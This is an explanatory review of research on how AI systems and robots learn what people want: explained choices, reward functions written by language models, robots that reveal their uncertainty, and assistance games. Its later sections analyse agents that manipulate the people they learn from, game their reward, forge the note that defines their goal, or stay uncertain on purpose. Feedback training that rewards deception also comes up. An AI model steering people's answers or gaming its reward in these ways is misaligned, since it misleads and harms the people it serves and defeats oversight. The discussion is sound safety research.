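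If an explanation names the only feature that mattered to a choice, the robot can infer comparisons that the person never made. Suppose someone prefers coffee in a blue cup to tea in a white cup "because it's coffee". The robot can infer that they would also prefer coffee in a white cup to tea in a blue one. With six features of which only one matters, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways to swap the other five between the options, so one explained choice can provide up to 32 comparisons, including the original.

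The assumption can also be wrong. If the coffee was hot and the tea cold, swapping the temperatures creates a preference for cold coffee over hot tea, which the person may not share. They did not mention temperature because they did not have to trade it off against the choice of drink. Peng and colleagues limit the risk by swapping only the values in the pair that the person saw, rather than assuming that a feature is irrelevant everywhere, but this would not prevent the mistake about cold coffee.

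In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, the full method learned more accurate rewards from fewer examples than a method that used comparisons alone. The feature comparisons and the swaps each helped, and the advantage was greatest when few features mattered. The method also worked on a flight-booking task with descriptions written by real people, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". For each description, GPT-4 listed which of the eight features were relevant.

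Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people and divided them into three groups of 12, one for each type of question. Explained choices again led to the best reward functions, and the people who gave them did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who compared every feature but gave no explanation did take longer, which is strange because those who gave explanations also had to compare every feature. With groups this small, the difference may be due to chance, and it is too early to conclude that explanations take no extra effort. The participants were also applying reward functions that the experimenters had given them, so they knew exactly what their reasons were, whereas people do not always know the reasons for their own tastes.

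### Telling and showing

Demonstrating a task is easy for the teacher, but the learner has to work out why the teacher acted that way. Explaining in words shifts the work to the teacher, who has to guess what the learner does not know. *Show or Tell?* reports an experiment in which many teachers who used chat and saw the same things as their learners immediately named the most valuable objects, pink circles, but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. A learner who can ask questions does not have to rely on the teacher to guess that triangles need explaining.

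*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) compares teaching by language with teaching by demonstration, using pairs of artificial agents that had to develop their own ways of teaching. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. Language also lost less of its effectiveness when the teacher was not very competent, which matters for an AI that helps people with things they cannot do well. But these agents invented their own languages, so the comparison may not apply to English.

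There is rarely a good reason to use only explanations or only demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model uses each to clarify the other. It identifies from the person's words which parts of a situation matter, and a training penalty discourages the learned reward from depending on the rest. When the words are vague, the model uses the demonstration to infer what the person probably meant. For example, if a robot has watched someone carry a cup in a wide arc round a laptop and is told "Stay away from that", it can infer that "that" is the laptop and that the arc was deliberate. The method generalised well in simulation and on a real robot.

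### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can skip this reasoning about speakers and write the reward function directly, as a short computer program. The best-known system that does this is Eureka. It gives a model the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then trains a robot on the reward function the model writes. The model then gets a summary of the training results and uses it to write a better version. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. A related system, Text2Reward, matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of the 17 tasks it was tested on, and can revise its programs when a person comments on the results.

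Language models are evidently very good at the engineering that Abbeel and Ng found tedious. But these tasks already had a measure of success, and the difficulty was finding a reward that would train a robot to meet it. When someone explains how they like their kitchen run, they are also defining success. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) take up this problem in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, arguing that people care about how an agent does a task, and that a single reward for each state and action often can't capture this. For example, "Grind the beans before you fill the tank, and go slowly when you're carrying cups" specifies the order of two jobs and a rule that applies only while carrying cups.

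Their system has the language model write two reward functions. The upper one scores the choice of the next subtask, given the situation and the previous subtask. The lower one scores each movement, given the current subtask. Qian and colleagues prove that this pair can express strictly more than a single reward function over the same states and actions. A designer could get much the same effect by adding the current and previous subtasks to the state, but would first have to realise that they were needed. In experiments that included human participants, agents trained with two-level rewards completed their tasks and followed the descriptions more closely than agents trained with single-level rewards.

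Breaking up the task also helps keep reward programs simple. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier systems, including Eureka and Text2Reward, for treating a task as a whole. The resulting programs tend to be very complex and often need human feedback or a long search to get right. In the paper's own method, the language model writes simpler rewards for a series of short subtasks.

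It may be better still to have the language model compare options instead of writing the reward function. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a language model uses the person's description to judge which of two options is better, and a separate procedure called EARS fits a reward function to many such judgements. The resulting functions matched the true reward better than those the model wrote directly in every setting tested except one, a traffic simulation with a realistic description. The improvement was largest where the directly written functions had done badly. However, EARS needs far more calls to the language model. Its success fits the earlier observation that judging a result is often easier than producing it, which seems true of language models as well as people.

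However the model produces the function, it has to guess at whatever the description leaves out, and the finished program doesn't show which parts were guesses. According to a survey, *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a program must compile, run and accurately reflect what the person meant. A computer can check the first two automatically. For the third, inverse reward design suggests a sensible approach, which is to treat the program as one more piece of evidence and keep considering other readings of the description. Otherwise the person has to find the mistakes in the code, and most people who can explain what they want could not do that.

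## How can the AI show the person what it has understood?

A teacher who cannot see what the learner already knows has to guess what to explain next. Suppose the kitchen robot has worked out that the person likes coffee, but thinks it equally likely that they do or don't take milk. The robot would gain 1 bit of information from hearing "I take milk" and none from hearing "I like coffee". A person who doesn't know which fact the robot is missing, and mentions one of the two at random, conveys half a bit on average. In the optimal solution of a CIRL game, the person chooses actions based on the robot's current belief, which they can calculate because they see everything the robot sees and know exactly how it learns. Real people can't do that calculation, so the robot has to show them what it believes.

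*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In one study, some people gave all their demonstrations before the robot began to learn. They repeated themselves more, took longer and reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned during the teaching and requested particular examples. Signs of learning can also mislead teachers. In several studies, the robots followed a script and were not learning, but their gaze and responsiveness suggested that they were. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help these robots learn.

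### Questions that reveal what the robot knows

A robot's questions give its teacher some idea of what it has learned, whether or not the designer intended this. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that learns to put away dishes by showing the person two paths and asking which is better. It has learned from earlier answers that the dishes belong in a stack, but not how high above the table to carry them. The question with the highest information gain compares two paths whose heights differ as much as possible. One path stays low and stacks the dishes, while the other stays high and so never stacks them. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot still hasn't learned about stacking.

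Habibian and colleagues model how the person reaches this conclusion. They summarise what the robot has learned as a list z\*, which contains the mean and standard deviation of each feature over the paths the robot might currently choose. The person treats the paths in a question as a sample of what the robot has in mind:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp( −‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖² )

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the means and standard deviations of the features across the paths in question Q. Bayes' rule, applied to the last few questions, gives the person's belief b_H about what the robot has learned. The robot then asks the question that maximises

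information gain + λ × b_H(z\*)

where λ sets how much importance it gives to keeping the person informed.

In the dish example, the robot is certain that the dishes should end up at distance 0 from the stack. Its estimate for the height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The feature values below are made up to show how the model compares three questions.

| The two paths | Distances from the stack | Average heights | exp( −‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z\*‖² ) | What the answer teaches about height |
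|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then stacks; high, never stacks | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.60 | Most |
| Low then high; high then low; both stack | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.91 | Nothing |
| Low throughout; high at first; both stack | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.00 | Nearly as much |

Habibian and colleagues present the middle question as the most revealing and the bottom one as the compromise. But with these numbers, the bottom question scores highest even on their measure of how revealing a question is, because its heights differ by exactly as much as the robot's uncertainty. The two aims conflict more when the robot is almost certain. A revealing question then shows two nearly identical paths, so the answer teaches the robot very little, though by then it has little left to learn. Habibian and colleagues prove that if the person's preferences are fixed and their answers consistent, information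 gain falls towards zero and the robot ends up asking purely revealing questions.

In simulations with 100 users, users learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen only for information gain than from random questions. The robot learned about as slowly from questions chosen only to reveal its learning as it did from random ones. The combined method matched the better of the two on both how much users learned and how fast the robot learned. The simulated users had to remember about three questions, because those who remembered only the latest one never improved their understanding of the robot.

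People can interpret such questions too. In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask revealing questions and correctly judged which of three preferences it was still unsure about. Habibian and colleagues then compared the combined method with information gain alone in two small in-person studies. In the first, ten people found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing, and they were about equally satisfied with what the robot learned under either method.

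The second study, with ten other people, tested whether this understanding was useful in practice. In a sorting task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered the combined questions realised that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not this one. With information gain alone, they were unsure about all three. In a dish-stacking task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. With the combined method they stopped after about six, but with information gain alone they answered all twelve and never decided that it was ready. The groups were small, but halving the number of questions is a substantial benefit.

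### Asking the agent to explain a reward

A person can also ask the agent directly what it has learned. In *REVEALE* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023), the person can choose a state and ask the agent to explain the reward it gives that state. The agent replies with the reward and how much each feature contributed to it.

In one example, a self-driving car has watched a driver stop whenever someone crosses the road with dogs. The driver wants the car to stop for people or dogs. But because no dog appears on its own, the recordings also fit a reward function that ignores dogs, one that rewards stopping only for people with dogs, and one that rewards stopping for anything, including leaves and plastic bags. If the car learns to stop for dogs only when people are with them, it may not stop for a stray.

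The driver can find the mistake without thinking of the stray. If they ask about the familiar case of a person with a dog, the explanation will show that the car gives the dog little weight. When the driver rejects this explanation, the car offers explanations from two candidate reward functions, and the driver picks the one closer to what they meant. This repeats until the driver approves the explanation for every state they chose to check.

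The same method would solve the problem of the two buttons on the drinks machine. If the person asked the robot to explain the reward for pressing the left button, it would attribute the reward either to the coffee or to the button itself. The person could then spot a mistake before anyone installed the new machine.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is simply the list of weights. A single correct explanation of this kind, written by the person, would therefore settle the reward function. Writing one is hard, so Mahmud and colleagues also analyse choices between two explanations. Each choice between randomly generated explanations halves the set of candidates on average, so eliminating x per cent of them takes

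log₂( 1 / (1 − x/100) )

choices, or about 3.3 for 90 per cent. Explanations that show the size of each weight but not its sign are less useful. With n features, even a perfect explanation of this type can leave 2ⁿ candidates.

In a simulation of the dog problem, a car that learned only from ranked demonstrations scored −6.10 on average and −24 in the worst case. With choices between gradient explanations, it scored −2.60 every time, the best possible score. More demonstrations stopped helping after a certain point because they contained nothing about the unfamiliar situations. The car did worse with explanations that omitted the gradients' signs (−13.50) than with demonstrations alone, since it could learn that dogs mattered but not whether they were a reason to stop. In a route-planning task with a neural network as the reward function, gradient explanations raised the average score from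 −29.30 to −26.25, and the best possible score was −24.

These results are impressive for a method that checks only familiar situations. But the tests used programs in place of people. The programs gave accurate feedback and made 64 choices in the simpler tasks and 256 in the harder ones. A real driver would have to understand the explanations and know how much each feature matters to them, which people often don't know.

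### Proposals with reasons

An explanation can also improve the person's next answer. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2022) tested this with a computer game. A human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map with bombs on it. The scouts have four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. The game gives the commander each goal's importance as a percentage of the total, but the scouts start by assuming 25 per cent each. In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts then update their estimate and move without proposing new routes, so the commander cannot simply steer them.

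When the commander accepts a route, the scouts raise their estimate of how important the goals it serves are. They also assume that the commander is trying to teach them. The commander can accept or reject each of three proposals, which gives eight possible combinations of replies, and the scouts assume the commander chose the one most likely to move their estimate towards the truth. The pragmatic listener reasons in much the same way when asking why the mushroom guide chose a particular sentence.

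The scouts propose the plan that is best under their current estimate of the commander's reward function. Yuan and colleagues decided against choosing proposals by information gain because the most informative proposal is usually the most uncertain, and would give the commander a poor impression of what the scouts had learned. If the scouts' best plans all ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see what the scouts have misunderstood.

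Yuan and colleagues divided 135 students into three equal groups and used the same learning algorithm in each. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the scouts' ranking of the goals matched the true ranking. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Group | Reasons given with each proposal | Match with the true ranking (τ) | Average length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | None | 0.2 | 20.8 minutes |
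| Brief explanation | The main benefit | 0.4 | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanation | Benefits, costs and changes in the scouts' priorities | 0.5 | 32.3 minutes |

Explanations clearly helped, and the advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game. Since the algorithm was the same, the improvement must have come from better replies. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.5 means that the scouts still ordered only three quarters of the pairs of goals correctly, compared with 60 per cent for a τ of 0.2.

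The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant for the scouts' learning, but it was for the commanders' understanding. Commanders who saw only proposals got no better at estimating the scouts' current priorities during the game, while those who saw full explanations were the most accurate from the halfway point onwards. A brief explanation may therefore be enough for teaching, but someone deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised would benefit from a full one, even though full explanations made the game about ten minutes longer. Dallas and colleagues similarly found in their review that systems that made their learning more visible often required more work from the teacher.

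None of the explanations increased trust. Yuan and colleagues suggest this may be because the scouts always reached their destination, whatever they had learned about the commander's priorities.

### Naming what is unclear

Yuan's scouts explained their plans, but a robot can also tell the person what it does not know. Merker and colleagues' robot did this with the distance between the coffee cup and the laptop. A language model first removes features that should not matter, such as the distance to an apple. To decide how much variation in a remaining feature is suspicious, the robot then compares the feature with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either did or did not attend to it.

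In their first study, twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand to give it new demonstrations. Beforehand, the robot either gave no guidance, performed the path it currently rated best, or named the unclear feature. The reward score fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot performed its path, but rose by 0.021 after it named the feature. People who watched the robot often misjudged which feature was unclear, probably because one path shows what the robot would do but not how sure it is.

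The explanation helped mainly by changing how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, the robot assumed that people were attending to the laptop, so it learned about the laptop mostly from the new demonstrations and about everything else from the old ones. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Explanations also did not reduce workload. Only five of the twelve people preferred them, and another five preferred watching the robot.

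Asking for more demonstrations also puts more work on someone who has already struggled to show the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) therefore have the robot ask which of two paths is better. The robot first fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about the weights to the demonstrations, then adjusts it according to how well the demonstrations covered each feature.

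| Feature | Example | Average weight in the new belief | Certainty (1 / variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well demonstrated | Keeping the cup upright | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned from the demonstrations |
| Unclear | Distance to the laptop | 0 | 0, so the belief is flat |
| Irrelevant | Distance to the apple | 0 | c × the typical certainty for a well-demonstrated feature |

The number c is the share of ten language model replies that call the feature irrelevant. Merker and colleagues call the result an *informed prior*. The robot still chooses questions by information gain, but since most of its uncertainty now concerns the laptop, it tends to show paths that differ in their distance from the laptop. It can also tell the person that it is uncertain about this distance and ask them to focus on it. It then assumes that the answer depends only on this distance.

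The standard method starts from the unedited belief, so the robot has to use its early questions to correct what the demonstrations wrongly suggested about the laptop. Merker and colleagues compared the two methods in two simulated tasks, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Each task had four relevant features and four distractors, and the demonstrations left one or two of the relevant features unclear. Averaged over all 20 combinations of task and unclear features, the informed prior led to a reward 13.0 per cent higher after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove task with two unclear features. Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding misleading evidence about unclear features, because discounting the distractors alone helped less. But if the robot wrongly classes a well-demonstrated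 feature as unclear, it discards good evidence and starts off worse.

In another test, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations left the distance to the cat unclear, even after ten questions the standard method brought the knife much closer to the cat than the informed prior did.

In a study of the coffee task, twelve people answered ten questions about each of two unclear features. Each person tried both the standard and the informed prior, with and without explanations. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). They helped about equally on their own, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand, and reduced workload from about 25 to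 17 on a 100-point scale.

The study found no significant support for two hypotheses, that explanations would make people feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.11) and that people would prefer having them (p = 0.23). One participant found it "definitely easier to teach the robot" after hearing what was unclear, but another was not sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

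This is good evidence that naming the gap helps people answer, but the study did not test whether the robot can find the gap itself. The experimenters told it which feature was unclear, and the initial demonstrations came from a simulation. Comparisons were much less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 on the same scale), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

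### The cost of directing attention

Directing a person's attention to one feature loses information about how to weigh it against the others. Someone who looks only at the laptop will usually choose the path further from it, whether they care about the laptop a little or a lot. How often they choose the nearer path gives some idea of how much they care, but the robot learns more if they also have to consider another feature, for example because the path further from the laptop tilts the cup.

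This drawback appeared in the simulations. When one feature was unclear, the reward with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues trace the decline to a limit on the weights, whose squares can add up to at most 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for keeping the cup upright and 0.4 for staying away from the laptop. If answers about the laptop alone push its weight up to 0.9, the weight for keeping the cup upright can be at most √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. The robot then gives the laptop about twice as much weight as the cup, when it should be the other way round. With two unclear features, the reward did not decline like this, and the robot did about as well with explanations as without them.

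Explanations still improved the reward for the twelve real participants after ten questions, perhaps because people do not ignore the other features as completely as a simulated user does. People's attention does shift, though. In the earlier study, demonstrations varied more in the features the robot had not named once it had named one.

Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot resolves each feature. Nobody has tested when to do this, or whether changing the instruction midway would confuse people. The simplest version would be to finish with a few questions that have no instruction. Those questions might be the hardest to answer, since some of Habibian and colleagues' participants did not know what to choose when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right.

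## Must the AI finish learning before it acts?

Most of the robots described so far learn what the person wants before they start work. People rarely help each other this way. A friend helping with dinner will wash up while waiting to hear what is on the menu, and will ask where the big pan goes when they are holding it. An AI can be designed either way. In *reward learning*, one module infers what the person wants and passes the result to a second module, which acts on it. In *assistance*, a single agent does both jobs, so it can prepare now for something it plans to learn later.

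The most ambitious version of reward learning was once a naive plan for making advanced AI safe. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the plan, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward function. CIRL was partly a response to the problems with this plan. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, explains why it helps to combine learning the reward function and acting on it. Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, discussed the argument on the podcast TalkRL.

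### A pie for Alice

Alice wants a pie but is still at the office, where the robot can't reach her. It does not know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie.

We can illustrate what this is worth with made-up numbers. Suppose Alice will be home in 90 minutes, the crust takes an hour to make, and filling and baking the pie take another hour. The right pie earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and each hour Alice waits after getting home lowers the reward by 0.2. She is equally likely to want any of the three fillings.

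| Plan | Chance of the right pie | Alice's wait | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a filling and start baking | 1/3 | 0.5 hours | 0.23 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 1 | 2 hours | 0.60 |
| Make the crust, wait for Alice, ask, then fill it | 1 | 1 hour | 0.80 |

A reward-learning robot can't form the third plan. Its learning module can ask questions but can't make pastry, and its acting module treats the belief it receives as final. Running the two modules in turn wouldn't fix this. The acting module would, for example, finish the crust half an hour before Alice arrived and fill it with apples, because it doesn't take into account that she will soon settle the question.

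Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance game with two restrictions: in the first phase the robot and the person can only communicate, and in the second the robot acts without asking anything. So an assistant that plans optimally can't do worse on average than a reward learner with the same beliefs, because it could always choose to ask everything first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar game, with a learning phase and a deployment phase.

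Merging learning and acting also helps the robot skip questions that don't matter. On TalkRL, Shah imagined a new household robot that asks its owner when they like to have dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. All the answers are informative about the reward function, but only the acting module can predict which situations will come up. A robot that does both jobs can wait to ask about aliens until the question seems likely to matter. With 100 possible questions, each with a 5 per cent chance of ever mattering, asking them all in advance takes 100 interruptions, while asking only when needed takes five on average.

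A designer could give a reward learner some of this by using a good forecast of the decisions ahead to choose the questions with the highest value of information. But the forecast has to cover everything the robot may ever do, because the robot can't ask more questions later.

The assistant can also learn from what the person is doing and help with the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. An assistant using standard IRL would watch her make the whole pie and could help only with the next one.

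These arguments are about ideal agents. Shah acknowledged that the paper defines a mathematical problem and considers agents that solve it optimally, but does not address how to build them. He also distinguished how a system behaves from how people train it. Developers could use ordinary human feedback to train a system that then behaves as an assistant, so the argument is not an objection to learning from feedback as a training method.

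### Actions that cannot be undone

Some mistakes an agent could make while learning are permanent. To avoid them, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) has a person judge simulated behaviour. Its method, ReQueST, first uses recorded experience to learn how the environment responds to actions. It then generates simulated episodes, and the person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The agent starts work only once the person is satisfied with the predictions.

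ReQueST looks for the episode τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the probability of the episode under the agent's learned model of its environment, and λ sets how realistic the episode must be. J scores how useful the labels would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it. One favours episodes on which the networks disagree, and another favours episodes unlike any the person has already labelled. A third picks behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger. The last picks behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes loopholes. For example, a vacuum robot that had learned to value dumping dirt and cleaning it up again would show the person a simulated episode of this before acting in the real world.

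In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner by the goal, far from the trap, but after deployment it started in the opposite corner, next to the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on places the agent had visited in training. They did not learn to identify any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the deployed agent never entered one.

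Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that questions about unlikely places would help, but in a car-racing game, the most realistic episodes worked best. Programs with access to the true reward function supplied the labels, whereas a person might struggle to judge a strange, half-plausible image of a road. The agent also has to learn how the world works. In these experiments it did so by exploring at random, which could be dangerous in a real kitchen. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead, or reusing one round of exploration for many later tasks.

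ReQueST makes a good case for asking about dangerous actions before taking them, but an assistant could ask the same imaginary questions between jobs. An ideal assistant would also have its own reason to put off irreversible actions. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), by Alexander Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli, examines assistance games in which the agent finds out its true goal only at some later step. The best policy balances the reward the agent expects to earn in the meantime against its ability to achieve a range of goals afterwards. If the agent learns its goal at step t, it should maximise

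(expected reward before t) + γᵗ × (average, over the possible goals, of the best value obtainable from the state at t)

Suppose the kitchen robot has made some pastry, and Alice will want either a fruit pie (with probability 0.70) or a quiche. Adding sugar now saves a little time, worth 0.10, but makes the pastry useless for quiche. If the right dish is worth 1 and γ is close to 1, adding sugar has an expected value of 0.10 + 0.70 = 0.80, and leaving the pastry plain has a value of 1. The robot therefore leaves it plain, even without a rule against making a mess.

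This protection depends on the accuracy of the robot's beliefs. If the robot wrongly gives quiche a probability of 0.05, adding sugar appears to be worth 1.05, so it adds the sugar. A robot that had to ask Alice first would have found out about the quiche. Finishing the learning first is therefore most useful as a safeguard against overconfidence, and it makes sense to require it where mistakes are permanent.

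### Steering the answer

Suppose cherry pie is easier to make than apple, because the cherry filling comes in a tin but the apples need peeling. A robot rewarded for making whatever pie Alice asks for would gain by getting her to ask for cherry. A separate learning module has no such incentive, because it earns nothing from the finished pie. This is a stronger argument for separating learning from acting, because a more capable agent would be better at steering Alice's answer.

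*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the problem using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker if banking is the right career, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if medicine is. It accepts the first parent's answer. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right, because the remaining 9 is still more than the 1 it would get by asking its father.

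They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function that it should expect to end up with. For an unriggable process,

Σ_h P(h | π) × E[ R | h ]

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and E[R | h] is the average reward function that the process would settle on after h. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never takes a course that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. Every riggable process, by contrast, would lead to such a sacrifice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

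Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. With or without the switch, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch.

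The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but can't change. If the child knows that its parents agree on a career but not which one, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also show how to make any process uninfluenceable, by defining the right reward function as the one the agent would have learned under some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour has an incentive to write the note itself. Telling it to maximise what that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on removes the incentive, because a forged note is no evidence about that.

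The experimenters tested this on a small grid with the father one square to the left of the agent, the mother two squares to the right, money above and a stethoscope below. Each step lowered the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent treated both careers as equally likely until it received its first answer, which it accepted. The counterfactual agent used the answer the mother would have given if asked, which the experimenters also counted as correct.

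| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Reward it really gets | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
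| The parents agree, with either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent makes a trip to hear an answer it already knows. The second case is more worrying. The agent can predict that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it avoids asking and stays uncertain because that is convenient.

The counterfactual method fixes the incentive, but someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely, and the agent has to work out what would have happened under the default policy. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a serious problem for interactive learning, because much of its appeal is that people can correct the agent as it learns.

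### Does the objection apply to CIRL?

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, had already argued that CIRL agents would manipulate people. CIRL specifies little about how the person behaves, except that they know the reward function. Armstrong argued that if the agent models the person as perfectly rational, and can predict and influence what they do, it could force them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Richer models of human error would not help, since the agent would try to manipulate those too.

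In the discussion under Armstrong's post, the AI safety researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano replied that an agent in a CIRL game treats the person's true reward function as already fixed. Taylor gave an extreme example. An AI thinks there is a 0.40 chance that a person likes heroin. Being given heroin is worth 5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't, and people report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time. Giving the drug therefore has an expected value of

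0.40 × 5 + 0.60 × (−5) = −1

The AI can't raise this estimate by anticipating a favourable answer. It expects the person to say "I like it" with probability 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.44. That answer would raise its belief to 0.73 and its estimate of the drug's value to 2.27, while the opposite answer would lower them to 0.14 and −3.57. The probability-weighted average of the two estimates is −1 again, so the AI leaves the person alone.

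Taylor then described an agent that would misbehave. Suppose it correctly predicts that anyone who has just received heroin will say they like it, but still interprets the answer as 80 per cent reliable. It expects every forced dose to end with an estimate of 2.27, so it administers the drug. A Bayesian agent that used the same prediction to interpret the answer would learn nothing from it, so its belief would stay at 0.40 and its estimate at −1.

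Christiano concluded that an agent would steer its own learning only if the designer set by hand how it updates on what it observes, instead of deriving the update from a model of the person, or if the model treats the person's preferences as a consequence of the agent's actions. The child who accepts any parent's answer meets the first condition. The later definition of an uninfluenceable process rules out both conditions, so by 2020 the two sides largely agreed on what a safe learner would look like.

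Armstrong did not accept Taylor's reconstruction. He had in mind an agent that assumes people are always rational and knows that someone who has been forced to take heroin will take more. The agent can explain this fully by supposing that people like heroin when somebody forces it on them. A consistent Bayesian agent would reach this conclusion before it acts, so it would give people the drug because it falsely believes they will like it, not to change what it will learn. The remedy is a better model of people, since a separate learning phase with the same bad model would go wrong too.

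The reply therefore defeats the objection to CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, because θ is drawn at random before either player moves. It is much less reassuring about systems that people actually build. Armstrong answered that most proposals for learning values violate the condition, and Christiano himself doubted that anyone could make a good enough model of how people's behaviour depends on their preferences. An AI trained to produce answers that people rate highly is close to the child who accepts any answer. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that such training can reward deception, because people sometimes rate unhelpful behaviour highly when it has fooled them.

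The assumption that preferences are fixed is also not quite true. A year of cherry pies may well change what Alice likes. If the designer includes such changes in the model, it becomes more accurate, but the robot also gains a reason to steer Alice toward whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy, unless the designer decides in advance which of her tastes should count.

### Assistants that learn on the job

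Some systems first learn in simulation how to interact with people, and then learn what a particular person wants while helping them. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two programs together on a grid of 25 squares with ten objects of two types. Only one program, the principal, was given the type to collect. Each object of the right type earned the pair 1 point, and each wrong one lost them 1. The other program, the assistant, received no reward during a game, so it had to infer the right type from the principal's behavior.

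| Average score per game | Principal alone | Principal and assistant | Principal and an assistant that knows the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving is free | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Each move by the principal loses 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

When the principal faced a high penalty for moving, it made a small movement or none, and the assistant inferred the target and collected nearly everything. When each program could see only the neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the principal until it saw a move that revealed the target, then left to collect objects by itself.

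Another version led to something like a conversation. There was one object, and in half of the games the assistant already knew whether to collect it. The principal lost points for moving, so it was wasteful to volunteer information that the assistant might not need. During training, an assistant that did not know learned to signal this by moving into the principal's view. The principal then approached until it could see the object, and took one further step only if the assistant should collect it. Nobody had programmed this question and answer, which appeared because they increased the shared reward, as the theory of assistance games predicts.

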